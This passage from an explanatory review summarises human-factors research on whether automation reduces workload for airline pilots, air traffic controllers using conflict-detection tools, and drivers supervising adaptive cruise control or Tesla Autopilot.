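3. compare the new route with the chart, close any gaps and re-enter altitude or speed limits that the change has deleted;
4. check each other's entries before activating them;
5. set up the radio guidance for the new runway and make sure that it is long enough;
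6. talk through the new approach, including what to do if they have to abandon the landing;
7. re-engage the automatic navigation and confirm that the aircraft is following the new route.

Meanwhile the aircraft keeps descending, and one of them has to fly it and answer the radio. Without a flight management computer they would still have to discuss and set up the new approach, but they would have nothing to reprogram. The burden of reprogramming depends on when the change comes:

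Share of remaining time = time to reprogram and check ÷ time left before landing

Pilots who are 30 nautical miles from landing and covering 3 nautical miles a minute have ten minutes left. If reprogramming and checking the computer takes four minutes (an invented figure), it uses 40% of that time. The same change made 40 minutes before landing would use 10%. Pilots can avoid the reprogramming by steering with the simpler autopilot functions, and may choose these from the start if they expect controllers to change their instructions. But then they have to plan the descent without the computer's help when they are busy.

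### How Boeing 757 pilots judged their workload

The Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with this kind of automation, had a computer that could guide it from shortly after take-off until it had slowed down on the runway. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study for NASA of 757 crews at two US airlines. A "glass cockpit" is one in which computer screens replace many of the dials. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, asked pilots about their experience with the 757 and how it compared with aircraft they had flown before. They were enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload.

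His questionnaire had 36 statements, which pilots rated on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement was that automation does not reduce workload because it gives pilots more to monitor. Pilots split almost evenly between agreeing and disagreeing. Many held strong views, but an average would have made them look neutral.

In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* (1990), Wiener wrote that automation reduced physical work but placed heavy demands on planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Workload could go up or down, and pilots spent less time looking outside near airports. Air traffic control also limited their use of the 757's automation, especially for descents. Wiener argued that workload varied because automation removed work in quiet phases such as cruise and added it in busy ones, when pilots had to reprogram the computer.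 He called this "clumsy automation", a term Balfe and colleagues later applied to railway signalling. It may also explain why his pilots disagreed, since some could have been thinking of a night over the Atlantic and others of an approach to a crowded airport, and both could have answered accurately.

In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots of Boeing 757s and 767s at another US airline. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and received 562 usable responses. These pilots had more experience with automation than Wiener's, and on average they leaned towards thinking that it reduced workload. But they were more inclined than Wiener's pilots to agree that setting up the automation could take longer than flying by hand. Both can be true if automation reduces the work of a flight overall but makes certain parts harder.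 Hutchins and colleagues suggest that busier skies may have required more reprogramming in flight, though the two airlines may simply have had different policies.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more likely to think automation reduced workload, while pilots with more total flying hours were less likely to. Pilots may get better at using automation with practice, or those who like it may choose to fly automated aircraft more. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and only a fifth of the pilots surveyed in 1998 replied. Opinions also don't show how pilots use any capacity that automation frees.

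### What pilots think about while the automation flies

For *Thoughts in Flight*, Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly an arrival into New York in a simulator. The pilots had an average of 11,000 hours' experience and used the automation as they normally would. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task in front of them, about something else to do with the flight, such as planning ahead, or about something unrelated, such as dinner. This gave 144 answers, which the researchers broken down by situation:

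| Situation when asked | Immediate task | Wider flight | Unrelated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the descent themselves | 50% | 29% | 21% | 24 |
| Using the computer for the descent | 27% | 56% | 18% | 120 |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 50% | 43% | 7% | 28 |
| Meeting the target | 26% | 53% | 21% | 116 |
| Operating the automation | 47% | 51% | 2% | 43 |
| Not operating it | 24% | 52% | 25% | 101 |

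The first two rows favor automation. When pilots used the computer for the descent, they thought less about the immediate task and more about the wider flight, and their minds wandered about as often as without it. The freed attention seems to have gone to flying. However, thoughts about the wider flight included what the pilots might later have to enter into the computer, so some of this attention may have gone to work the automation created.

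Pilots thought less about the immediate task when they were meeting a target than when they were missing one, but the significant shift was towards unrelated thoughts. Casner and Schooler conclude that pilots use only some of their free time to think about the flight. They also suspect that minds wander more on real long-haul flights, because the pilots in their study had a short, demanding task and knew that someone was assessing them. The comparison between levels of automation is weaker than it looks, since pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 answers came from the lower one.

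In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by assigning one pilot to fly and the other to monitor. The monitoring pilot has to call out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) tested how well pilots monitor.

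Sixteen 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours, took the monitoring role in a simulator for two arrivals and an approach. The other pilot flew one arrival with full automation and one by hand. The monitoring pilots missed 35 of 142 required altitude calls (25%), and only one of them made every call.

Unlike people in vigilance experiments, the pilots did not get worse at monitoring over time. Each flight lasted about 16 minutes, and other duties kept interrupting their monitoring. These interruptions also caused them to miss calls. They made 82% of the calls that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment.

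The pilots also reported mind-wandering on 36% of the occasions when an experimenter asked about their thoughts. On arrivals, they had a new altitude to watch for immediately after each call. Pilots who reported unrelated thoughts at the next question had made 68% of their calls, compared with 91% for those thinking about the flight. On the approach, those with unrelated thoughts had made 92% of their calls, compared with 70% for those thinking about the flight. There, the pilots fitted most of their unrelated thoughts into gaps between altitude changes. Mind-wandering therefore seems to do little harm when people can choose a safe time for it, but they cannot always do so.

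The monitoring pilots' minds wandered about equally often whether the other pilot used full automation or flew by hand. The rates were 33% and 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent about which condition had the higher rate.

The pilots' role made more difference. The same pilots also took the flying role, which with full automation was mostly monitoring too. They had similar amounts of time free from other tasks in both roles, but reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as the flying pilot and 41% as the monitoring pilot. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role makes people feel less involved. If so, how pilots use freed capacity depends on what they feel responsible for as well as on how much is automated.

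Time on task may matter more on longer flights. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2024) had 31 students with no flying experience monitor and correct a simulated aircraft's altitude for 90 minutes while also doing a memory task. The autopilot handled the rest of the flying. Mind-wandering rose from 11% to 29%. The result may not apply to airline pilots, since the students were inexperienced and the task was new to them and repetitive, but 90 minutes is closer to the length of a cruise than 16 minutes.

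Mind-wandering may also affect how well pilots cope without automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner and colleagues, reports how well the pilots from the monitoring study flew by hand. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as working out the next navigational step, and their performance on these tasks was linked to how often their minds wandered when they used automation. This partly supports Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without use, but suggests that thinking skills are more vulnerable than the handling skills she emphasised.

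### Whether one pilot could fly the cruise alone

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and it would let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, are a separate and more ambitious proposal.

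The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one person to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. Airbus also stresses the value of a well-rested pilot in command. There is a precedent for smaller crews. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing designed the 767 with a cockpit for two, plus a version for three in case unions or regulators insisted.

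The proposal to have one pilot work alone during cruise is a useful test of whether automation lowers workload, because it requires automation to free considerable attention. That pilot must be able to do everything two pilots would do in cruise and, if something goes wrong, cope alone until the other is ready to help.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results of a study for EASA by Dutch and German aerospace researchers on flying with one pilot at the controls. The study used two sets of simulator experiments, a large survey, interviews and earlier research. In the simulator, pilots flying alone in cruise rated their workload as comfortable or lower and reported being bored throughout. Automation therefore seems to free enough capacity for one pilot to manage in normal cruise, where underload is the more likely problem.

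When a problem arises, the lone pilot has to fly, navigate and talk to controllers, and may also have to deal with the cabin or a technical failure. Waking the other pilot adds a briefing to this work. People are often groggy after waking, a state called sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. European rules already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise, and guidance calls for 20 minutes' recovery before taking control. The experiments assumed longer breaks of 150 minutes, including waking and a briefing.

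The experiments did not find that sleep inertia harmed performance. Crews handled an engine fire as well during a one-pilot segment as during normal operations, although they had trouble working as a team again after the second pilot returned. Few pilots took part, so this is weak evidence that the risk is small. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.

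This last case shows why workload is an incomplete test. The second pilot also checks the first pilot's decisions, and Rutten and colleagues found no system or procedure that could fully replace this. The second pilot would also notice if the first became incapacitated, which took an average of 90 seconds in one simulation. The researchers judged that existing sensors were less accurate at this than a colleague. Toilet breaks would also be a problem without a second pilot, since pilots take one about every two hours on average.

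A second pilot may help the first stay involved, though the missed altitude calls show that a second pilot is not a perfect safeguard. *Thoughts in Flight* cites an earlier study by Casner in which even a perfunctory conversation about where pilots were and where they were going restored the awareness that navigational automation seemed to have reduced. A pilot whose colleague is asleep has nobody in the cockpit to talk to. One manufacturer proposes regular visits from cabin crew, which might relieve boredom but would not provide a check on flying decisions.

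Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that one-pilot cruise was as safe as normal operations. This is weaker than claiming that it is unsafe. They could not judge how well some of the planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. Their conclusion puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers, which seems right for a change that removes an existing safeguard.

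Pilots' organisations want to go further. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation should provide extra safety for two pilots and cannot replace one of them. It lists workload, fatigue, incapacitation, security and uncorrected errors among the risks, and doubts that the industry could ever reduce them to a tolerable level. The European Cockpit Association called the findings a "reality check", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Pilots have jobs as well as safety at stake, and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the simulator results support at least the pilots' concerns about cross-checking.

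EASA accepts that it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend one-pilot cruise, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants to see in cockpits first, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and take over some safety functions automatically. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025. On that timetable, the European requirement for two pilots on large airliners will not change in 2026. The agency considers full single-pilot operations unlikely within the next decade.

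## Air traffic controllers with conflict-detection tools

An airline pilot in cruise looks after one aircraft, while an air traffic controller may handle 18 or more at once. Even without automation, the controller's job is mostly mental, since it consists of watching, predicting and talking. A tool that checks for aircraft on course to come too close to each other therefore takes over mental rather than physical work, and usually leaves the controller to decide how to respond.

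### How controllers keep aircraft apart

*The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) describes the work of controllers who handle high-altitude traffic in the United States. They look after a block of airspace called a sector, accept each aircraft as it enters and hand it over to the next sector as it leaves. Their top priority is to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to break both limits are in conflict, and the controller has to issue a clearance, such as a new altitude or heading, to at least one of them.

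The number of pairs that could come into conflict grows faster than the number of aircraft:

Pairs = aircraft × (aircraft − 1) ÷ 2

Going from 18 aircraft to 22, a 22% increase, raises the number of pairs by 51%, from 153 to 231. Controllers cope by grouping aircraft into familiar patterns instead of studying each one. They call the result "the picture", which is roughly what researchers mean by situation awareness.

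A conflict probe is software that does compare every pair. It projects each aircraft's path from its position, speed and flight plan, and works out how close any two will come. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly at 8 nautical miles a minute towards a point where their routes cross at right angles. One is 80 miles from the point and the other is 84. After t minutes:

Distance between them = √[(80 − 8t)² + (84 − 8t)²]

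The two aircraft are closest after about ten minutes, at 2.8 miles apart, so the probe would raise an alert. But if the second aircraft flew 5% slower than the probe assumed, they would pass 5.8 miles apart and the controller would not need to act. A probe that looks far ahead gives controllers more time but also more false alerts. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation management human-in-the-loop simulation*, aimed to measure how the reliability of alerts depends on factors such as the tolerance the software allows around a predicted path.

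A conflict probe searches for conflicts and leaves the controller to act on them. Under a proposal called Free Flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers would intervene only if separation fell below a certain value. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, say this makes the controller a manager of exceptions. A controller who steps in early may disrupt a solution the pilots have already worked out, while one who waits may have too little time left. In a third arrangement, a machine both finds and resolves conflicts, either for all traffic or only for simple flights. Automating only simple flights creates mixed conflicts, in which a person controls one aircraft and the machine controls the other.

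These arrangements remove different parts of the job, so evidence that one of them lowers workload does not carry over to the others.

### Controllers who watch traffic they do not control

In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested the role that Free Flight would give controllers. According to the research notes *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), 14 certified controllers handled simulated traffic averaging 11 or 17 aircraft. In the active condition, they looked for conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them. In the monitoring condition, when they spotted a conflict, they only clicked a button.

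Controllers missed 15% of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Whether they were controlling or monitoring made no significant difference to the share they missed. On average, they gave 251 seconds' notice of a conflict when controlling and 197 seconds' when monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection only in heavy traffic, by almost two minutes.

Controllers' NASA-TLX ratings rose with traffic but did not differ significantly between controlling and monitoring, and the objective measures of workload showed the same pattern. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active control required less monitoring but added the work of resolving conflicts, so the two effects cancelled out. If they are right, controllers who no longer resolved conflicts got no relief because monitoring became harder. This is plausible, since a controller who has just told an aircraft to climb knows where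 it is going. Controllers did remember more altitudes when they were in control (17% against 6%), though the difference was marginally significant.

The result has other possible explanations. Workload may have been high in every condition, which would leave little room for differences to show. The controllers were also new to traffic that did not follow fixed routes, and might have become better at monitoring it with practice. Because pilots were supposed to make the decisions, the experiment may not show how controllers would monitor a machine.

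Controllers in the monitoring condition also had to find conflicts unaided. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid, again in simulated Free Flight. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. Workload therefore seems to fall because the search for conflicts is automated, not because controllers lose the authority to act.

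The relief had a drawback in Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment, where the aid was inaccurate and controllers detected one particular conflict better manually than with its help. As in Parasuraman's earlier experiments with automated gauges, people who had help with monitoring were worse at noticing what the automation missed. One conflict is not enough to estimate how often this would happen. But the automation they studied was meant to reduce workload at peak times, when controllers are least able to double-check it.

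### A conflict probe in a two-person team

A simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave less favourable results for workload. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 certified controllers with an average of 15 years' experience controlling traffic. They worked in pairs. The radar controller talked to pilots and issued clearances, while the data controller helped watch the traffic, telephoned neighbouring sectors and used the automation.

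Each pair handled light and heavy traffic with three sets of equipment. The first was paper flight strips, which carry the details of each flight. The second was a list of electronic strips that marked aircraft in conflict but did not show which other aircraft were involved. The third added a map of the conflicts and a way to test a new altitude, speed or route before using it. This version predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, marking them in red if aircraft would pass within 5 miles of each other and in yellow if they would pass within 12.

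Willems and Heiney's abstract states that automation increased workload, but their detailed results are more mixed:

| Workload measure | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Average of ratings given every three minutes | Tended to rise, but not significantly |
| Highest of those ratings in each run | Higher with the full probe than with electronic strips; neither differed significantly from paper |
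| NASA-TLX | No significant overall effect; time pressure tended to be higher with the full probe |
| Rating of how hard they had worked | Higher with the full probe than with paper |

None of these four measures showed that the probe made the job easier, and two showed a significant increase in at least one comparison. But the controllers rated their workload as only moderate even with the full probe.

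The most likely reason for the increase is that the probe changed how the two controllers worked together. Eye tracking showed that data controllers looked at the radar display less as automation increased. They also spent less time on chores such as keeping aircraft labels from overlapping. The radar controller lost some of this help, and the data controller had new information from the probe to read and act on.

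In light traffic, data controllers used the full probe to plan ahead, and had longer telephone calls with neighbouring sectors about conflicts that were still some way off. In heavy traffic, the radar controller needed their help again, and they used the probe less. Controllers also said they trusted it least in heavy traffic, although its calculations were the same. Wiener called this pattern clumsy automation.

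Controllers' situation awareness was lowest with the electronic strips. With the full probe, it did not drop in light traffic, but in heavy traffic controllers felt less aware of potential losses of separation and did worse on some questions about their sector. An expert observer noticed no effect of automation on their awareness, but he mainly watched the radar controllers, who were not using the tool.

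The experiment is better evidence about introducing a probe than about using one long term. None of the controllers had used the probe before, and they had three days of training on it, compared with years of practice with paper strips. Controllers from centres that already had a prototype told the researchers that they rarely used it for long-range planning. Only six controllers completed the whole design. The first ten participants did not experience every condition, and the researchers filled the gaps with the overall average, which pulls the conditions closer together and makes the data look less variable than they were.

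### What the alerts themselves add

Controllers must check every alert, and many alerts can be false because most pairs of aircraft are not in conflict. Suppose there are 22 aircraft, which form 231 pairs, and four of those pairs are in real conflict. A tool that finds all four and wrongly flags just 2% of the others will raise about nine alerts, more than half of them false. Controllers may respond to a false alert by issuing an unnecessary clearance. Designers can reduce false alerts by making the tool wait until its predictions are more certain, but controllers then get less warning.

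A later simulation tested where to show the alerts. Eight controllers each ran a busy sector alone. The probe's alerts always appeared on the assistant's display, as they did in real control rooms at the time, and in some runs they also appeared on the main radar display. Adding them to the radar display had few effects on workload and let controllers more efficiently correct clearances that would have caused a conflict. When the display also showed yellow alerts for near-conflicts, controllers talked more on the radio. The amount of talking does not show whether the yellow alerts prompted useful early action or unnecessary instructions.

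Some tools also need controllers to enter information before they can make predictions. In a trial of an alerting tool for traffic near airports, controllers reported similar workload with and without it, but their physical workload rose slightly when they had to type in each altitude they assigned. They liked the tool and felt it kept them more aware of potential conflicts, so a tool can be worth having even if it doesn't lower workload.

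### Resolving a conflict that a machine has found

If a machine finds the conflicts, controllers may know less about the surrounding traffic when they have to resolve one. NASA tested this in 2015 with eight retired controllers, who had an average of 25 years' experience. In one condition, they watched the traffic, found conflicts and resolved them, as controllers do today. In the other, the radar display stayed blank until the automation found a conflict. It then showed all the traffic, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and went blank again once no conflicts remained.

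Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, report the results of the hour-long runs, in which traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, about the level at the time, or 22. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes and then answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic.

| Measure | Machine detects, 18 aircraft | Controller detects, 18 aircraft | Machine detects, 22 aircraft | Controller detects, 22 aircraft |
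|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 to 6) | 1.69 | 2.48 | 2.11 | 3.12 |
| Correct answers about traffic | 75% | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| Time to answer correctly | 6.9 s | 6.2 s | 7.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Time from detection to clearance | 47 s | 70 s | 43 s | 66 s |

Workload was significantly lower at both traffic levels when the machine detected conflicts, as expected, since controllers had nothing to look at for part of the time. A real conflict-detection tool leaves the traffic on the screen and the controller responsible for watching it, so the experiment probably shows the most that automated detection could reduce workload.

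The controllers answered about as many questions correctly in both conditions, but took about a second longer when the machine detected conflicts, a small but statistically significant difference. They issued clearances sooner after the machine had found a conflict, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An analysis that added 20-minute runs seemed to show the opposite. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues found that controllers issued a clearance within 30 seconds for 59% of the conflicts they had detected themselves and 49% of those the machine had detected. In the hour-long runs alone, the figures were almost equal, at 53% and 51%. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because the computer logged its detections automatically, while controllers had to type an entry and may have forgotten to do so straight away.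 Controllers also sometimes had to untangle overlapping labels when the display came back on.

The controllers' strategies for resolving conflicts are more informative than their speed. When they detected conflicts themselves, they often waited and fitted the clearance into a larger plan for the sector, but when the machine detected them, they tended to fix each conflict soon after it appeared, which Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix". Simple changes of altitude were also attractive because a change of heading requires a second instruction to put the aircraft back on course, and by then the display might have gone blank. The blank screen may therefore explain some of the change in strategy. But controllers who see only the next problem are likely to solve only that problem, and a workload rating does not measure the resulting loss of efficiency.

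### Automating the routine work instead

In NASA's companion study, *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, Edwards, Homola and colleagues left controllers to find conflicts and automated their other tasks. They tried four ways of dividing the work, with traffic 20% above the level at the time. Their eight retired controllers also had an average of 25 years' experience and may well have been the same people, so the two studies are probably not independent.

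Controllers who only had to detect conflicts rated their workload at 3.09 on a five-point scale. Their rating rose to 3.46 when they also accepted and handed over aircraft, and to 3.71 when they dealt with pilots' requests and neighbouring sectors as well. Automating the other tasks therefore lowered workload. But controllers who only had to detect conflicts took an average of 340 seconds to report one, compared with 282 seconds when they also did the handovers. They also took longer to answer questions about the traffic.

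The extra work may have helped because accepting and handing over each aircraft made controllers look at it and update their picture of the traffic. Without these tasks, they may have had too little to do (underload) and been less engaged. Another explanation, from Edwards and colleagues, is that the reports were slower because controllers used their freed capacity sensibly. Controllers with time to spare often let a situation develop before deciding that two aircraft really are in conflict, which avoids unnecessary instructions. But the controllers were also slower to answer questions about the traffic, which somewhat favours underload because they had nothing to gain from delaying those answers.

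Claudatos analysed archived data from eight retired controllers to see whether automating routine tasks helps more in heavy traffic. Workload rose with the number of aircraft. Conflict detection was significantly worse in heavier traffic only when controllers did the routine tasks themselves, which suggests that automation offset some of the effect of the extra aircraft. But controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when traffic was lighter and the routine tasks were automated. These results would favour automation that switches on as load rises.

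Edwards and colleagues' controllers detected conflicts faster when they did the handovers by hand, even with 20% more aircraft than usual, which makes the benefit of automation in heavy traffic look less certain. Automation may have kept detection times steady as traffic grew, but they were slower than with manual handovers. Neither study is large enough to settle the matter. Retired controllers may also find current traffic and new software harder to handle than working controllers do, but their long experience could have helped them keep track of the traffic with little effort, so it is hard to say which way their retirement skews the results.

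### How lower workload becomes more traffic

Authorities have seldom wanted automation just to give controllers an easier shift. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed cost savings and reductions in staffing among the possible reasons for automating. When Willems and Heiney ran their simulation, planners expected US air traffic to grow by up to 60% in a decade, and hoped that automation would let the system handle more aircraft. If a tool reduces the work that each aircraft requires, managers can give each controller more aircraft:

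Share of the hour occupied = aircraft per hour × minutes of work per aircraft ÷ 60

Suppose a controller handles 24 aircraft an hour and each takes 2 minutes of work, which occupies 80% of the hour. A tool that cuts the work to 1.6 minutes per aircraft reduces this to 64%. If managers then raise the traffic to 30 aircraft an hour, the controller is back at 80%. If the tool then fails, 30 aircraft at 2 minutes each will fill the entire hour and leave no time for anything unexpected. In practice the workload would be even higher, because the work of finding conflicts grows with the number of pairs of aircraft, which rises faster than the number of aircraft.

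In NASA's study, controllers rated their workload lower with 22 aircraft and automated conflict detection (2.11) than with 18 aircraft and no automated detection (2.48). When they had to find the conflicts themselves, they rated 22 aircraft at 3.12, and in those runs they had been watching the traffic from the start. A controller who lost the tool halfway through a shift would have the same number of aircraft to manage but know less about where they were going. A manager who looked only at the lower rating could miss this risk and conclude that one controller can safely handle about 20% more traffic.

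With enough traffic, controllers can no longer take over by hand. Homola (2008), in *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, compared manual, computer-assisted and fully automated conflict resolution at up to three times current traffic. Tripling 18 aircraft to 54 increases the number of pairs more than ninefold, to 1,431. No controller could build a picture of that many aircraft from scratch in the few minutes before a conflict, so the system would need another machine as its backup, or a way to thin out the traffic quickly. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic service providers, questions in *Monitoring* (2022) whether controllers should move into a monitoring role at all, because their ability to improvise keeps the system working when something unforeseen happens.

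## Drivers using adaptive cruise control and partial automation

A driver whose car steers and controls its own speed may have nothing to do for long stretches except watch, while an air traffic controller with a conflict probe still talks to pilots and decides how to keep their aircraft apart.

### Three roles for the driver

Adaptive cruise control, which carmakers have sold since 1995, holds a set speed and slows the car when it catches up with another vehicle, while the driver steers. Partial driving automation also steers, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when it makes a mistake. The engineering body SAE International classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). In highly automated driving, which corresponds roughly to Level 3, drivers may look away and do something else, because the car warns them in advance if they have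 to take over.

Averages for adaptive cruise control and high automation come from a review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*:

| Measure | By hand | Adaptive cruise control | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload, 0 to 100 (32 studies) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car (12 studies) | 100% | 112% | 261% |

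The workload figures are ratings on the NASA-TLX or a similar scale of effort. For the second measure, people did small tasks on a screen at their own pace. Someone who finished 10 tasks a minute when driving manually would finish about 11 with adaptive cruise control and 26 with high automation.

Adaptive cruise control made little difference to either measure. De Winter and colleagues explain that people who steer have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds, so they can't look at a screen for long. This limit disappears once the car steers as well. An earlier simulator study by Young and Stanton, cited in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), shows the same pattern. Drivers rated their workload at 57 out of 100 when driving by hand, 44 when the car controlled its speed, 41 when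 it steered and 12 when it did both. Automating speed alone lowered the rating by 13 points and automating steering alone lowered it by 16, but automating both lowered it by 45. The extra drop is probably because drivers no longer had to attend to the road all the time.

The figures for high automation are therefore a poor guide to the workload of drivers who must keep watching the road. Drivers who complete 261% as many tasks on a screen have spent much of the journey looking at it, which drivers using partial automation are not supposed to do. The figure shows how much attention is freed when nobody supervises the car.

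The review also counted any system that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated, so its average includes some partial automation. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) later identified six conditions in the review that matched Level 2. In those, workload was 13.5 points lower than in manual driving, compared with about 21 points lower for the automated conditions as a whole. Most of the studies used simulators, where drivers may find it easier to relax because a mistake by the automation cannot hurt anyone.

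An experiment on a test track near Stuttgart separates the effect of having to watch from the effect of the automation itself. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, had 23 people each take three 17-minute rides in a prototype Volkswagen Golf. In one ride they drove by hand. In another the car drove, and the researchers told them to supervise it constantly and step in if it failed. In the third the car also drove, but the researchers told them it would ask them in advance if they had to take over.

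People rated their workload 14 points lower when they could wait for a request than when they drove by hand, and 11 points lower than when they had to supervise. Workload ratings for supervising and driving by hand did not differ significantly. The car went round the same track each time, so much of the reduction seems to have come from being allowed to stop watching. But people were also sleepier when they could wait for a request than when they drove by hand. The track had no ordinary traffic, and none of the 23 participants had used an automated car before.

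### Ratings and reaction times in a Tesla

Stapel and colleagues measured both reported workload and spare capacity on real roads. Their paper's title, *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, summarises the main result. Sixteen people drove a Tesla Model S for about 150 kilometres on Dutch motorways in March 2017. Eight were Tesla owners, and nearly all of them used Autopilot, the car's partial automation, every day. The other eight had never used driving automation.

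Everyone drove both by hand and with Autopilot on the Amsterdam ring road, which had heavy traffic and many slip roads, and on a straight, quiet motorway, where most drivers ended up behind a lorry at about 85 km/h. Each of the four rides included five minutes of a detection-response task, in which a tone sounded every three to five seconds and the driver responded by pressing a button strapped to one finger. After each ride, drivers filled in the raw NASA-TLX.

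| Drivers and road | Rated workload by hand | Rated workload with Autopilot | Reaction time by hand | Reaction time with Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, busy road | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Novices, busy road | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Experienced, quiet road | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Novices, quiet road | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

On the busy road, experienced drivers rated their workload half as high with Autopilot as without it, yet they reacted more slowly to the tones. Novices reacted more slowly too, and their workload ratings hardly changed. Across both groups and both roads, reactions were 38 milliseconds slower with Autopilot. The slowdown was 64 ms on the busy road and 13 ms on the quiet one, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

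These delays are small, but driving by hand slows responses on this task by an average of only 52 ms compared with not driving, according to the international standard for the detection-response task. Supervising Autopilot on the busy road therefore added slightly more delay than driving by hand adds over not driving. Drivers also missed a few more tones with Autopilot, but not significantly more.

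Stapel and colleagues conclude that experienced users underestimate how much attention supervision takes. The experienced drivers' ratings of mental demand fell too, so the reduction in physical work from automated steering, which the NASA-TLX also counts, does not fully explain why the two measures differ. The ratings may also reflect satisfaction with the car. The researchers found the Tesla owners through an owners' forum, and people who bought a system and like it may rate everything about it favourably.

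Stapel and colleagues discuss a theory that would explain why Autopilot did not free mental capacity. Skilled drivers stay in lane and keep their distance automatically, with almost no mental effort, so handing these tasks to a machine saves them little. They must also check what the machine is doing, a new task that has not become automatic. The theory would explain why reactions did not get faster, but not why they got slower.

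The sample was small, with 16 drivers, and reaction times were missing for two of them and ratings for one. One of the experienced drivers was the study's safety instructor, who had already watched eight people take the test. The eye tracker crashed so often that it recorded only two drivers in full, so nobody knows whether the experienced drivers watched the road as closely as the novices did. The researchers also reminded all the drivers to stay attentive, and an instructor sat beside them. The results therefore describe supervision as the manufacturer intends it, and owners driving alone may supervise less.

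If experienced users do underestimate the work, those who feel that Autopilot has halved their workload may think they have attention to spare for a phone, even though their reactions suggest they have slightly less to spare than before.

### Road studies with higher and lower ratings

Other road studies have produced very different workload ratings. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) had nine employees of a car company use Tesla's Autopilot on British motorways. The drivers had advanced driver training but were new to the Tesla. Each followed a lead car on two drives of about 32 minutes, and on one drive they also pressed a button at every bridge.

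The drivers rated their workload at 19 out of 100 on average, and the average fell from 21 on the first drive to 16 on the second. Heart rate also fell in eight of the nine drivers. The bridge task barely changed the workload ratings, and drivers detected 88% of the bridges. They took over from Autopilot 13 times in total, most often because it had not anticipated a vehicle merging in front of them.

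These drivers did not find supervision hard, but the study cannot show whether it was easier than driving by hand. Nobody drove the route manually, and with only nine drivers, the researchers did not run statistical tests. Following a lead car also left the drivers with few decisions to make. The fall in heart rate may have nothing to do with automation, since researchers have found the same decline on long manual drives.

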